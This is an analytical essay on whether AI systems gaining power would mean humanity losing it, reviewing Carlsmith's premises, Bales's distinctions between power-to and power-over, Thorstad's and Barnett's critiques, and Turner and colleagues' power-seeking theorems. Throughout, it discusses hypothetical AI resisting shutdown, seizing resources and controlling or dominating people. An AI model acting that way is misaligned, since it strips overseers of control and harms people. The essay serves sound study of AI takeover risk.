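# Whether AI Can Gain Power Without Humans Losing It

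## The argument that AI's gain in power would be humanity's loss

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that some means, such as resources and survival, serve almost any final goal, so agents with very different goals will tend to pursue them. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. An AI system whose only final goal is to prove mathematical theorems would still have a reason to seek more computers and the energy to run them, because with more of both it could search for more proofs. It would also have a reason to stay on, because it can't prove theorems once switched off. The same reasons would apply if its final goal were to play chess or make cheap steel.

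Many people who expect catastrophe from advanced AI reason that an AI with its own goals would gather power, and that humanity would lose power as a result. The first claim is not enough to establish the second, because one party can often gain a great deal without anyone else losing.

The idea goes back to the computer scientist Steve Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *The Basic AI Drives*, which appeared in print in 2008, Omohundro (2007) argued that an AI with a harmless goal may still do harm. He claimed that sufficiently advanced systems of any design have "drives", tendencies that are present unless designers counteract them. In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a March 2008 conference lecture, Omohundro (2009) used the example of a chess-playing robot. The robot resists being turned off because it can't play chess when it is off. It also wants space, time, free energy and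 matter, and has no built-in reason to care whom it hurts in getting them. The claim that it lacks a reason to care is separate from the claim that it wants resources. Resources would help it play chess even if it cared about hurting people, and a robot that didn't care might still have no occasion to hurt anyone.

Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) gave the thesis its present name and listed five things that agents with many different goals have reason to want: survival, keeping their goals unchanged, better thinking, better technology, and resources. Bostrom also claimed that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, so an AI might be far cleverer than any human and care only about the digits of pi. He argued from these two claims that nobody can assume such an AI would leave human interests alone.

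### Carlsmith's six premises

The most detailed version of the argument is Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), a report written at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. It concerns misaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals differ from those its makers intended or that people would accept. Carlsmith gave each premise a probability, assuming the premises before it are true.

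1. By 2070 people will be able to build, at a price they can afford, AI systems that outdo the best humans at work that brings power (science, strategy, hacking, persuasion), that make plans, and that understand what power would do for those plans. (65%)
2. People will have strong incentives to build them. (80%)
3. It will be much harder to build such systems so that they do not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do and that still look attractive to deploy. (40%)
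4. Some deployed systems will seek power in unintended ways and on a large scale, doing more than $1 trillion of damage between them. (65%)
5. This power-seeking will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power. (40%)
6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe, an event that destroys most of the value humanity's future could have had. (95%)

Multiplying the figures gives about 5%. Carlsmith called this number unstable, since it ranged from roughly 1% with optimistic inputs to roughly 40% with pessimistic ones. In May 2022, he raised the overall estimate to more than 10%.

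The step at issue is from premise 4 ("misaligned systems seek power") to premise 5 ("humanity loses power"). Carlsmith gives this step a probability of 40%, so he does not treat it as automatic. But his doubts are mostly about whether people would notice and correct the problem in time. He more or less assumes that AI systems and humans would compete for power, and asks who would win.

Premise 4 implicitly raises part of the same question, because it covers only gains in power that do damage. An AI company with no human staff that grew enormously rich by selling good medicines would gain power without satisfying premise 4. Someone who expects AI systems to gain power peacefully can therefore object to premise 4 before considering premise 5.

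### Kinds of power and kinds of gain

"Power" has at least two meanings in this debate. Power-to is the capacity to bring about a range of outcomes. Adam Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, gives the example of a researcher who finds a cure for cancer. The researcher grows rich and can do many new things, and so can the patients who survive because of the cure. Power-over is the capacity to get others to do what they would not otherwise do. A prison guard, for example, decides when the prisoners eat, walk and sleep, and can have this power only if someone is subject to it.

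Carlsmith defines power as whatever helps many kinds of agent pursue many kinds of objective, which is power-to. But the fourth premise, as summarized at the start of his report, refers to seeking "power over humans". If a reader misses this change in meaning, the definition alone can seem to imply that AI's gain in power would be humanity's loss.

An interaction is zero-sum if one side's gain equals the other's loss, and positive-sum if both can gain. If two households share a well that holds a hundred buckets of water in a drought, every extra bucket for one is a bucket less for the other, so dividing the water is zero-sum. If they dig the well deeper together and reach three hundred buckets, both can have more water, so the digging is positive-sum. The same two households can be in both situations in one week.

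Well water, land and energy are rival resources, meaning that one party can't use them while another does. Proofs and recipes are not rival, since any number of people can use them at once. Rivalry alone doesn't cause loss. If a well never runs dry, each bucket still goes to only one household, but no household has reason to mind what another draws. Loss begins when a rival resource is also scarce, and even then the party left with less may have sold a share willingly and at a good price.

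Strictly speaking, "zero-sum" requires a common unit for adding up gains and losses. When a guard gains obedience and a prisoner loses freedom, it is far from clear what subtracting one from the other would mean. Bales therefore avoids the term and asks only whether one party's gain in power always brings some loss of power for another. The answer is close to yes for power-over, at least where the power is illegitimate, and no for power-to. Bales calls illegitimate power-over domination, one of three forms of disempowerment he distinguishes.

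Relative influence is a party's share of the total say over what happens, as distinct from how much it can do in absolute terms. In a town with a hundred voters, each has one per cent of the vote. If a hundred newcomers arrive, each old resident's share falls to half of one per cent, even if the newcomers open shops and pay taxes that make every old resident better off. Relative influence is zero-sum because shares always add up to one hundred per cent. How much the old residents should mind losing share depends on what the newcomers vote for.

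### What critics and defenders hold

Critics of the step accept that power is useful but deny that its usefulness leads to conquest. They think the only power that agents with very different goals would reliably seek is the modest kind, gained by trade and by making things that others want.

David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, pulls apart three claims that people often run together:

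- Power would help many agents reach their goals.
- Many agents would in fact pursue power.
- Many agents would pursue so much of it that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose its own.

Carlsmith's conclusion depends on the last claim, but Thorstad argues that the leading arguments support only the weaker ones. Thorstad hopes to receive a salary every month, but he would not rob a bank even with no risk of getting caught, because he also cares about other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law.

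*Matthew Barnett's Shortform* reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. Barnett points out that the world is not zero-sum and that large scale and specialisation bring economic benefits. AI systems that share none of our values could still do well by producing things and trading them for human property and services. People might on balance be better off with such systems around.

These arguments would fail under different conditions. Thorstad's bank customer holds back because of what the customer values, and a "misaligned" AI may lack those values. Thorstad replies that a slightly misaligned AI, such as one that cared a little too much about people drinking green tea, would threaten nobody. To be dangerous, an AI would have to care very little about humanity's loss of power, or care so much about something else that this loss hardly counted. As evidence that capable systems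 need not be like this, Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, whether it would infect every living person with tumours to speed up cancer research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. I don't put much weight on this exchange, because a chat reply is mainly evidence that a system understands what people want. As Carlsmith had already noted, a system can understand what people want without pursuing it, and the hard part is getting it to pursue it.

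Barnett's argument doesn't require AIs to have good values, only a market in which they gain more by trading honestly than by taking what others have. This makes the argument stronger in one way, because it covers an AI that is wholly indifferent to people. But it also makes human safety depend on honest trade remaining the better option for AIs, which could change as they grow more powerful.

Bostrom defends the step from AI's gain to humanity's loss. He grants that an AI computing the digits of pi might cooperate with people for as long as that yields more digits, but says it would stop as soon as it expected more digits from a world without humans. He also doubts that its demand for resources would stay modest. With extra energy and matter, an AI could think faster, run for longer, keep backups and defend whatever it cared about, which could easily take more than one planet's resources.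 An AI might therefore begin by creating new wealth and still grow until its next gain had to come from something that people use.

The scale of that appetite depends on whether the AI has serious rivals. Bostrom's case is strongest for a single superintelligence (an AI far more capable than humans at almost every task that matters) with no serious rival. He concedes that competition from other powerful agents complicates the reasoning in ways nobody yet understands well.

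Carlsmith answers the point about human restraint with an example. Few people devote their lives to founding a billion-dollar company, but most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. On this view, people seek little power because gaining it takes them so much effort, and it may take a very capable AI much less. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that intelligent agents are naturally content with little. It is a weaker reply to Thorstad, because picking up a cheque takes nothing from anyone else. The example bears on how much power an agent would take but leaves open what the agent would do to others to get it.

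Defenders of the argument need not predict a war. Carlsmith allows that misaligned systems might gain power mainly by peaceful means, such as selling valuable goods and services. If they came to control most of the world's science, technology and growth, people could end up in the position chimpanzees are in now. No single human or institution rules the world, yet chimpanzees have no say in how it is run. This version of the argument assumes that influence is finite, whereas Bostrom's example of planet-sized projects assumes that matter is. Carlsmith briefly considers arrangements in which people and misaligned systems share power, but doubts they would last, because systems with long-term goals would still have a reason to seek a larger share.

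### What each kind of evidence can decide

Part of the disagreement is about logic. Conceptual analysis can establish whether a gain in AI's power-to implies a loss of human power and, if not, which extra premises would make the inference valid, but it cannot establish whether those premises are true. Mathematicians can prove what an ideal agent would do under stated assumptions, but some power-seeking theorems model a single agent, and these include no one else who could lose power. Researchers can use simulations with several agents to measure when one agent's gain narrows another's options, though the results depend heavily on how scarce they make the resources.

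Two bodies of theory can help test Barnett's claim about trade. Economic theory can show whether a much weaker party still gains from trade, provided that trade takes place and property is secure. Bargaining theory can help determine when those conditions hold, by identifying when a stronger party would rather make a deal than fight and when neither side can trust a deal to last.

Physical estimates of the matter and energy within reach help test the defenders' claim about scarcity by indicating how far AI systems could grow before they needed what people use. The structure of the systems' goals matters as much, because it determines whether they would want to keep growing until even a vast supply ran short, or would be satisfied with a modest one. Judging whether people would lose relative influence requires separate evidence about how economies and states respond to the people in them,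 since a population could grow richer every year while its say over the future shrank.

Experiments with language-model agents are the only direct observations of AI behaviour on the list. They can show whether existing systems trade, share or seize when all three are possible, but researchers design the settings and the stakes are usually pretend. History includes many cases of trade and dispossession between very unequal parties with real stakes, but all the parties were human.

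## Conceptual analysis: power to act and power over people

Bales grants that AI systems will seek power, gain plenty of it and have no concern for human flourishing, and asks whether people would then lose power. Most writers on AI takeover have focused on whether AI systems could seize power, and have said less about why this would reduce people's power.

### The simple argument and where it fails

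The quickest route from AI's gain to humanity's loss has two premises.

1. Power has a "dual nature": whenever one party gains power, some other party loses it.
2. AI systems will gain power.
3. So other parties, very probably including people, will lose power.

(The conclusion says "very probably" because animals or aliens could in principle bear the loss instead.)

Both premises sound right, but for different meanings of "power". Premise 1 is true of domination, or illegitimate power-over. Premise 2 is supported by instrumental convergence, which is a thesis about power-to. If "power" means power-to in both premises, premise 1 is false, as the cure for cancer shows. If it means domination in both, premise 2 says that AI systems will dominate someone, which nobody has yet given a reason to believe. The argument is therefore invalid because it equivocates on "power".

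Bales uses the term "dual nature" rather than "zero-sum" because a dual nature requires only that somebody lose some power when someone else gains it, and doesn't require a common unit for adding up gains and losses. This gives the defender a weaker claim to defend. If power-to lacks even a dual nature, it isn't zero-sum either.

This ambiguity is centuries old. In *Leviathan*, Thomas Hobbes defined power as a person's present means to get some future good, and counted eloquence and riches among those means. Elsewhere he wrote that power is simply the excess of one person's power over another's. Read (2012) points out in *Is Power Zero-Sum or Variable-Sum?* that under the definition in *Leviathan*, one person can gain power without another losing it. Conflict arises from the circumstances Hobbes goes on to describe, in which good things are scarce and people have neither trust nor enforceable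 law.

Some theorists define power in a way that requires a loser. Robert Gilpin, a scholar of international relations quoted by Read, holds that a state's power is always relative. Two states may both grow richer, but one can gain power only if the other loses it. Gilpin uses "power" to mean something close to relative influence, so his claim is true by definition. It applies to AI only if AI systems and people relate to each other roughly as rival states do.

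### Whether the two notions really come apart

Some philosophers don't accept the distinction this objection depends on. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Power* (2005), some theorists regard power-over as a kind of power-to, the ability to impose one's will on other people, while others think the two are different concepts. The simple argument fails on either view. If power-over is a kind of power-to, an AI that gains control of people gains power-to. But the argument requires the reverse, that an AI that gains power-to also gains control of people, and this doesn't follow, since someone who learns to swim gains an ability without gaining control of anyone.

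Pansardi (2011) makes a more serious challenge in *'Power to' and 'Power over'*, arguing that power-to also refers to social relations, so the two notions are aspects of a single concept of social power. This view has some merit, since a shopkeeper's ability to open on Sundays depends on the town not forbidding it and on customers turning up. Morriss replies, in *A response to Pamela Pansardi*, that people's dependence on one another is an important fact about the world but not part of the concept of power, which is the concept of an ability. For the argument about AI, Morriss's reply seems right. How far one party's abilities depend on another's varies, so anyone who infers a human loss from an AI's gain has to show the dependence in that particular case. Even if Pansardi is right about the concept, one aspect of social power can grow while the other stays the same.

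There is a better reason to doubt that power-to is always harmless to others. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) treats an agent's power as the range of outcomes it can bring about, with greater or lesser probability. In Tarsney's example, some friends are ordering a pizza. They all want mushrooms and green peppers, and they are all so meek that if anyone asked for something else, the rest would go along. Each has absolute power over the pizza without reducing anyone else's. But suppose they want different toppings and refuse to give way. One of them can now be sure of getting anchovies only if the others can't prevent it, so the power to settle the order is at least partly rivalrous.

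Power-to can therefore have a loser even when nobody gives an order, if the parties disagree about an outcome and neither will defer. Curing cancer has no loser because almost everyone wants it. But if an AI could bring about nearly any outcome with near certainty, people who wanted a different outcome could not stop it. Bales is right that power-to has no dual nature in general, but people can still lose when an AI's power becomes very large and its aims conflict with theirs.

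### Domination, incapacitation and disenfranchisement

"Disempowerment" is as ambiguous as "power", and Bales divides it into three forms.

Domination covers only illegitimate power-over because of cases like the honourable basketball coach, an example Bales takes from the philosopher Amy Allen's *Rethinking Power* (1998). The coach decides how the players train and who plays which position. They do things they wouldn't otherwise do, so the coach has power over them. But they have agreed to this, and the coach uses the power to improve their skills and advance their careers. It would be odd to say that the coach disempowers them. Bales suggests that legitimacy depends partly on whether the powerful party could act against the interests of the people subject to its power, but doesn't offer a full theory.

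Someone can have this kind of power without using it. A master who has never given the servants an order could still give one tomorrow, and the philosopher Philip Pettit counts that ability alone as domination. Bales accepts that if AI systems became very capable and numerous, and ran the main military and economic systems, they would plausibly dominate people in this sense even if they left everyone alone. AI systems that cared about people might prevent this by building institutions to restrain the others.

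This concession supports part of the simple argument. A large enough gain in power-to brings the ability to control people, and on Pettit's view that ability is already domination. Under such domination, people might still be as comfortable and busy as they are today, but their safety would depend on what the AI systems chose to do. Bales considers this potential domination fairly clear and concentrates on whether AI systems would actively exercise control.

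Incapacitation is the loss of the ability to build a good daily life, which includes getting food and shelter, forming relationships and finding something worthwhile to do. Disenfranchisement is the loss of humanity's influence over the course of civilisation. It concerns the species as a whole, so rule by one human dictator would not count, even though almost everyone would have no say. Human extinction would almost certainly cause disenfranchisement. Disenfranchisement could also make extinction more likely, because the people who now make many of the important decisions care whether humanity survives, and an AI in their place might not.

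These losses can occur separately. If an AI governed a population well, people might be disenfranchised and still live comfortably. A famine can incapacitate people without anyone gaining control over them.

### Control of people as a means to other ends

Bales offers two ways to repair the argument. One is to explain why an agent that wanted only power-to would also seek power over people. Controlling people's labour would help an AI get things done. Controlling people would also protect the power it already had, because they could otherwise switch it off or build a competitor.

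How much people would lose depends on how the AI used its control. Suppose it grew rich and hired them. On one view that Allen discusses, power over someone is domination unless the powerful party uses it for that person's benefit, so an indifferent AI would dominate its employees however well it paid them. On another view, it wouldn't dominate them if they in fact benefited. Bales favours the stricter view but adds that the harm of domination can be weighed against the benefits. By the stricter standard, many human employers probably dominate their staff too, so domination alone can be a fairly mild loss.

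Incapacitating people would need harsher control than removing them as a threat, which might only require an AI to keep them away from a few dangerous technologies, much as governments do now. The danger grows if the AI's goals cover vast scales and long periods, because it might then extract as much work as possible and suppress even slight interference. Disenfranchisement also depends on the AI having goals of this scope. For example, an AI whose only goal is to advise on one stock trade within the next minute has no use for control of civilisation.

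This repair also requires the AI's abilities to fall within what Bales calls the Goldilocks zone, where the AI is strong enough to overpower people but weak enough to need their labour or fear their interference. A weaker AI can't take control, and a stronger one has little reason to, since it does everything better than people do and they can't seriously threaten it.

If AI improves gradually, some systems should pass through the zone. Bales also allows that the zone may not exist, because any system able to overpower humanity might already be too capable to need or fear it. An AI with uneven abilities could widen the zone, because it might be brilliant at hacking and strategy but still depend on people to repair its power lines. People might also lose power only temporarily, if a system passed through the zone and then lost interest in them.

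The two motives for control may disappear at different levels of ability. An AI might stop needing human workers as soon as it had good enough robots. It would have reason to fear people for longer, because people who have built one very capable AI may be able to build another, which could be a serious rival even if its makers were not. The Goldilocks zone for fear may therefore extend to much higher levels of ability than the zone for labour. People would not be safe even from an AI that had left both zones because, as Bales notes, an AI that gains nothing from people has one less reason to avoid harming them.

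In a later essay, *A framework for thinking about AI power seeking*, Carlsmith observes that classic analyses of AI risk rely heavily on the assumption that AI systems could take over very easily and by many routes. Such easy takeover would affect this repair in two opposite ways. It would weaken the motive for takeover, because people who are easy to overpower are less of a threat. But it would also reduce the effort and risk involved, so a weak motive might be enough. If takeover is difficult, the AI faces a more complicated choice, which includes whether it would do better to pay people than to force them, a question for bargaining theory.

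### How people could lose power without anyone controlling them

In Bales's other repair, an AI could deprive people while gaining or using power-to, even if it never gives anyone an order.

Gaining resources can leave others with more or with less. A company that invents a better way to mine copper may leave more copper for everyone, but one that buys up all the copper near the surface leaves others with ore that is harder to reach, even if it paid a fair price. A capable AI might find it easier to steal resources than to produce them, which would deprive others more directly. What an AI builds with its resources can also change the conditions under which people live. Bales cites the sociologist Heinrich Popitz, who remarked that whoever plants trees or poisons forests decides what will be possible for later generations. Someone who poisons a forest need not have any authority over the people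 who live off it.

This repair doesn't depend on the Goldilocks zone, because the AI's motive has nothing to do with people. A developer who drains a marsh to build houses doesn't want the frogs' labor or fear them, but they lose their home because the developer wants the land. More capability would make such losses more likely, since a stronger AI could take and change more. So the argument from deprivation still applies at the very high levels of capability where the argument from control may fail.

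However, the AI must want enough that its goals conflict with what people need. Bales thinks systems with modest goals would need few resources, although enough of them acting at once could still strip an area as locusts do. Severe incapacitation becomes plausible if an AI with an unbounded goal can seize nearly everything. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, described the extreme case, in which an AI doesn't hate people but has another use for their atoms. Bales calls the thought chilling but says nobody has shown that AI systems will have goals of that kind.

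People could be disenfranchised if they were left with too little to sustain a civilisation of their own, or if they kept plenty but AI systems held nearly everything else.

### What a capable planner would want

Both repairs start from the claim that AI systems will seek power-to. *Robustness and Resource Control*, by the philosophers Levinstein and Rushing (2023), examines what that claim predicts. The paper considers a seven-step case for existential risk, focusing on the step that says AI systems will face a natural pressure to pursue power at the expense of humans. It distinguishes three things "power" could mean in that step.

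- **Resource control** is the ability to allocate or withhold things that matter to humanity, including other people's work and decisions. The president of the United States has a great deal of it. Control of one of Jupiter's moons doesn't count, because it wouldn't decide humanity's fate.
- **Goal-robust power** is being well placed to reach one particular goal despite setbacks. If two people are taking a bus to the airport and it breaks down, the one with money for a taxi has more of this power.
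- **Goal-agnostic power** is being well placed to reach many different goals. It matters to an observer who doesn't know what an agent wants and has to guess what it will do.

Levinstein and Rushing think a capable AI with a distant goal would predictably seek goal-robust power. It can't foresee everything, so it needs a position from which it can adapt. Chess players control the centre of the board for this reason, long before they can see a checkmate. The prediction follows from what planning is and doesn't require knowing the goal.

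Whether an agent would seek control of resources is much harder to predict, because what makes a plan robust depends on the agent's goal and abilities. Money helps with many goals, but it isn't much use to someone who wants to become a monk, and a mathematician who wants to prove theorems might refuse to spend twenty years getting rich. The presidency would seriously handicap anyone who wanted to play professional baseball. Levinstein and Rushing are more confident that an AI would try to survive, at least until it or a successor had achieved its goal.

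Their distinction also shows a gap in the usual definition of power. Carlsmith defines power as whatever helps many agents with many objectives, which is goal-agnostic power. But an agent with one goal wants what makes its own plan secure, and has no special reason to want what would help with many other goals. The two often coincide, as with survival and usually energy, but the overlap needs checking in each case.

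Levinstein and Rushing illustrate this with an AI that calculates the digits of pi. They suggest that it might prefer to keep a healthy economy going rather than seize chip factories, as is usually expected, because an economy can produce chips, improve their design and recover from disasters. That would give it a reason to want people around. They also imagine it seeding the galaxy with hardy microbes that calculate pi, as insurance against rival AI systems and cosmic accidents. This example is less comforting, because organisms engineered to survive in every environment could do people a lot of harm even if the AI had never tried to control anything people own.

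They also describe conditions under which taking over might be among the AI's best options. It might see people, or another AI they could build, as a threat to its survival. It might need large amounts of a raw material that people need too. Or it might kill people as a side effect, as people kill animals when they develop land. Bales identifies much the same routes to human loss.

Levinstein and Rushing call their conclusion "power-seeking agnosticism". They think it is unreasonable to be very confident that an AI would or wouldn't seek power without knowing its goal and how it could reliably achieve it. They personally estimate a 25% chance that an advanced AI system would pursue power in a way that poses an existential threat. They didn't calculate this figure, and it isn't directly comparable to Carlsmith's 5%, which also allows for the chance that people never build such systems or manage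 to correct them. But 25% is high for an event of this kind, so people can accept that the simple argument equivocates and still be very worried.

### Which notion each side uses

Some defenders include human disempowerment in a premise. Dung, in *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, claims that disempowering humanity is useful for many misaligned goals, and that misaligned AI would therefore try to do it. Others move from power to act to power over people within a few sentences. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) first describes power-seeking as keeping options open and explicitly sets aside robots that want to dominate people. It then describes a system that gains control over whatever could interfere with its objectives, including people, and concludes that empowering AI might disempower humans. This step is legitimate because the paper gives a reason for it, but the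 reason is about what a very capable AI "might" conclude, and the definition of power-seeking adds no support.

| Source | Claim | Notion of power | Does the claim imply a loser? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omohundro and Bostrom | Resources and survival help with almost any goal | Power-to | No |
| Carlsmith, definition | Power is what helps many agents with many objectives | Power-to (goal-agnostic) | No |
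| Carlsmith, premise 4 in summary | Misaligned systems will seek power over humans | Power-over | Yes, where the power is illegitimate |
| Dung | Disempowering humanity helps with many misaligned goals | Human loss of power as a means | Yes |
| *The AI Risk Spectrum* | Systems keep their options open and may control people who could interfere | Power-to, then power-over | Only the part about control |
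| Levinstein and Rushing | Capable planners protect their goals against setbacks | Power-to (goal-robust) | No |
| Thorstad | The usefulness of power doesn't show that AI would take enough to disempower humanity | Power-to in the premise, human loss in the conclusion | No |
| Barnett | AI systems can do well by producing and trading | Power-to | No |

The claims about power-to are compatible. Bostrom could accept that trade makes an AI richer, and Barnett could accept that an AI would want more energy. They disagree about what happens next, so defining power more carefully can't settle their disagreement.

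Dung's premise avoids the equivocation, but it needs separate evidence, because the usefulness of money and energy doesn't show that disempowering billions of people is useful.

### Whether the repaired arguments avoid the equivocation

With its missing steps written in, the argument from control looks like this.

1. AI systems will seek power-to and gain a great deal of it.
2. Controlling people would increase or protect that power, and would do so better than paying them or leaving them alone.
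3. So AI systems will seek control over people, and will be strong enough to get it.
4. They will use that control for their own ends, in a way that makes it illegitimate.
5. So people will suffer domination.

This argument doesn't equivocate, because premise 2 explicitly states the move from power-to to power-over, leaving it open to challenge. The doubts about the Goldilocks zone and about force are both doubts about that premise. Anyone who agrees with Thorstad can also reject the step from premise 2 to step 3, because an AI might have other values that hold it back.

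The argument from deprivation is simpler because it uses only one notion of power, power-to. AI systems gain the ability to act, and in gaining or using it they take or spoil what people need to act themselves. The argument also depends on the premise that AI systems and people will need the same scarce things, or that what the AI builds will make the world worse for people. This premise is about physical supplies and the AI's goals, so analyzing the word "power" cannot settle whether it is true.

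The word "disempowerment" can lead to a similar mistake at the end of either argument. Carlsmith's argument ends in an existential catastrophe, and domination alone isn't one. On the stricter view of legitimacy, a well-paid workforce with an indifferent AI employer is already dominated, and on Pettit's view so is a population that a powerful AI never troubles. Someone who proves domination in either sense and then concludes that there is a catastrophe has changed the subject, as the simple argument did. To reach Carlsmith's conclusion, a defender has to show that humans would be severely and lastingly incapacitated or disenfranchised.

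Bales guards against this by examining each form of loss separately, and finds that the worst outcomes require the strongest assumptions. The AI systems would have to pursue goals of enormous scope that people had failed to control, and be far more capable than people at the relevant tasks. Bales thinks the case made by Bostrom and Yudkowsky is relatively strong if those assumptions hold, but considers the existing arguments for the assumptions speculative and remains sceptical that a takeover will happen.

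## Theorems about a single agent

Both of Bales's repairs depend on the claim that AI systems will seek power-to, and several researchers have tried to prove a version of it. Their theorems concern one idealised agent alone in its environment. The theorems would support the step from AI's gain to humanity's loss only if they implied that someone else loses power.

The best-known theorems come from *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019), which appeared at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2021. They use a Markov decision process, a standard model of an agent making a series of choices. The model has a set of states, the moves open to the agent in each state, and the chance that each move leads to each next state, which depends only on the present state and the move. A reward function gives every state a number, which the agent collects each time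 it is in that state. A policy is a rule for what to do in each state, and an optimal policy collects the most reward over time. A discount rate between 0 and 1 sets how much later rewards count, from very little beyond the next step when it is near 0 to almost as much as present rewards when it is near 1.

### Two rooms and an off switch

In the main example, an agent stands between two rooms and can go left, go right or shut down. It can't come back from any of these. The right-hand room has two spots, and the agent can stay at either indefinitely. The left-hand room also has two spots, but the agent can stay at only one of them and must leave the other on the next turn. Shutdown is a single state that the agent never leaves.

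Suppose we assign the rewards 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 to these five places, one to each, and the agent aims to maximize its long-run average reward. The starting point and the doorways don't affect this average, because the agent passes through them only once. There are 120 ways to assign the rewards.

| Place that gets the 5 | Ways | Right is best | Left is best | Shutdown is best | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
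| Either spot on the right | 48 | 48 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Left spot where the agent can stay | 24 | 0 | 24 | 0 | 0 |
| Shutdown | 24 | 0 | 0 | 24 | 0 |
| Left spot where it can't stay | 24 | 8 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Total | 120 | 56 | 30 | 28 | 6 |

The fourth row is uneven because the agent can collect that 5 only every other turn, so its average on the left is halfway between 5 and the reward at the other left-hand spot. If the other spot has the 4, the average is 4.5 and left is best. If it has the 3, the average is 4, which ties with the place that has the 4. If it has anything lower, the place with the 4 is best.

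So going right is the best move almost twice as often as either alternative. Shutting down is sometimes best, but in 90 of the 120 cases the agent does strictly better by staying on.

Turner and colleagues measure the power that a state gives the agent with this formula:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × average of [V\*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here s is the state, γ is the discount rate and R(s) is the reward for being in s. V\*(s, γ) is the total discounted reward from following the best policy starting in s. The average is over many possible reward functions, because power in this sense is the ability to achieve a range of goals. Turner and colleagues subtract R(s) because the agent is already in s and can't change that reward. The fraction in front converts the total into a rate per turn, which stays finite as γ approaches 1.

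If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, shutdown has a power of 1/2, the average of one such number. Either spot in the right-hand room has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers, because the agent can go to the better spot and stay there. The left-hand spot where the agent can stay has a power of about 7/12 when γ is close to 1, which is less than 2/3 because the agent can spend only half its time in the other spot.

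### Why more options usually win

The proof swaps the rewards of the two rooms, spot for spot. If a reward function makes left better than right, the swapped version makes right better, because the agent can do everything in the right-hand room that it could do in the left-hand one. At least as many reward functions therefore favour right as favour left. Strictly more favour right because the right-hand room has an option that the left-hand one lacks.

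Turner and colleagues prove this for any environment in which one move leads to a copy of the options that another move leads to, provided the agent can't reach those options in some other way. "Most" here means that, for any reward function, at least as many ways of reshuffling its rewards among the states favour the move with more options as favour the other.

They also prove a result for agents that maximise their long-run average reward. Such agents tend not to end up in any one resting place, because one of the others is best under more reward functions. Shutdown is a resting place that can't lead to any other, so these agents tend to avoid it. In Pac-Man, for example, most reward functions would give the player a reason not to run straight into a ghost, even though most of them are nothing like the game's real score.

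Optimal agents do not always seek power, so the result is not true by definition. Turner and colleagues describe an environment in which one path leads to a junction with access to three end points, and another leads directly to two of the three. The junction has more power (3/4 against 2/3). But if each end point is equally likely to be the best, the direct path is optimal two times in three, because going through the junction to either of its two end points is a detour.

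The theorems cover agents that act optimally in finite environments they can observe completely. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli extend the counting to more kinds of decision-makers, including some that learn from experience and some that act at random. Turner has since come to see optimal policies as a misleading guide to alignment. Training uses rewards to adjust a system's behaviour, but this doesn't guarantee that the system will aim at reward.

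### Where harm to others comes in

None of these theorems measures what other people lose. A Markov decision process has only one decision-maker. Other people can appear only as part of the environment, affecting the probabilities of moving from one state to the next, and the formula for power doesn't measure what they can do. Going right is the agent's best move in 56 of the 120 cases, whether doing so locks someone out of their house or plants an orchard that feeds them.

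Turner and colleagues raise the possibility of harm to others when they discuss what their results might mean. They infer that agents of this kind would generally stop their designers from deactivating them if they could. They also conjecture that agents with γ close to 1 tend to gather resources "to the detriment of any other agents in the environment". They offer no proof of this, and write that they don't yet formally understand if, when or why seeking power in their sense disempowers anyone else. They also state that they haven't proved that a superintelligent AI would seek power.

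They do cite experiments in which an agent that minimises a human's options becomes hostile and one that maximises them becomes helpful. But these agents act directly on the human's power, while the conjecture is about an agent that cares only about its own power.

The introduction to *The Causes of Power-seeking and Instrumental Convergence*, a series of posts on this mathematics, takes the same step. It names gaining resources and staying alive as typical means, then adds that these "seem to involve taking power from humans".

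Shutdown is the closest the model comes to a conflict. If designers want to turn a system off and it prevents them, they have lost an ability they had before. But in the model, shutdown is an action the agent can choose, not something anyone does to it. To represent a conflict, the model would need to include the designers, their wish to turn the agent off, and some way for the agent to stop them. Even then, the designers would have lost the ability to shut down one system, which is far less than humans losing control of civilisation.

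### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad distinguishes three claims that people often conflate: Goal Realization (power would help agents achieve their goals), Goal Pursuit (agents would seek power) and Catastrophic Goal Pursuit (agents would seek enough power to permanently disempower humanity). Turner and colleagues count reward functions, so their theorems support something like Goal Realization. To reach Goal Pursuit, one also has to assume that real agents act optimally and have effectively random goals.

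Thorstad accuses Turner and colleagues of "premise shifting". A result about avoiding shutdown helps someone who already thinks an AI will try to disempower humanity, because it answers the objection that people could turn the AI off. But it doesn't give a reason to think the AI would try. The formal notion of power doesn't give one either, because an agent that seeks power in this sense puts itself in a good position to achieve its goals, and its goal might be to save the whales.

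This objection seems right about what Turner and colleagues prove. It has less force against someone who combines their result with Bales's argument from control. If an AI wanted to stay on, and could be sure of doing so only by controlling everyone able to turn it off, it would have a motive to disempower people. Thorstad accepts that the argument would work if agents saw full disempowerment as necessary. Whether it would be necessary depends on how strong the AI is and what else it could do, such as make a deal. The theorems don't cover either of these factors.

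For the next objection, Thorstad replaces the single shutdown state in the example with a large network of states called Dreamland. An agent that enters Dreamland can move between any two of its states but can never leave, and it only does something harmless there, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland has 96 states, and the agent can otherwise end up only in the four spots in the two rooms, the highest reward is in Dreamland in 96% of cases. The same reasoning used to predict that agents would avoid shutdown now implies that most agents would enter Dreamland and stay there.

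Defenders of the theorem can accept this conclusion, but then designers can easily remove the danger by giving their systems a Dreamland. Or they can reply that a sophisticated agent would see that one sheep is much like another and value all of Dreamland about as much as a single state. Thorstad has some sympathy with this reply but points out that anyone who makes it gives up the method of counting states. If 96 states can have the weight of one, nobody can conclude much from shutdown being only one state.

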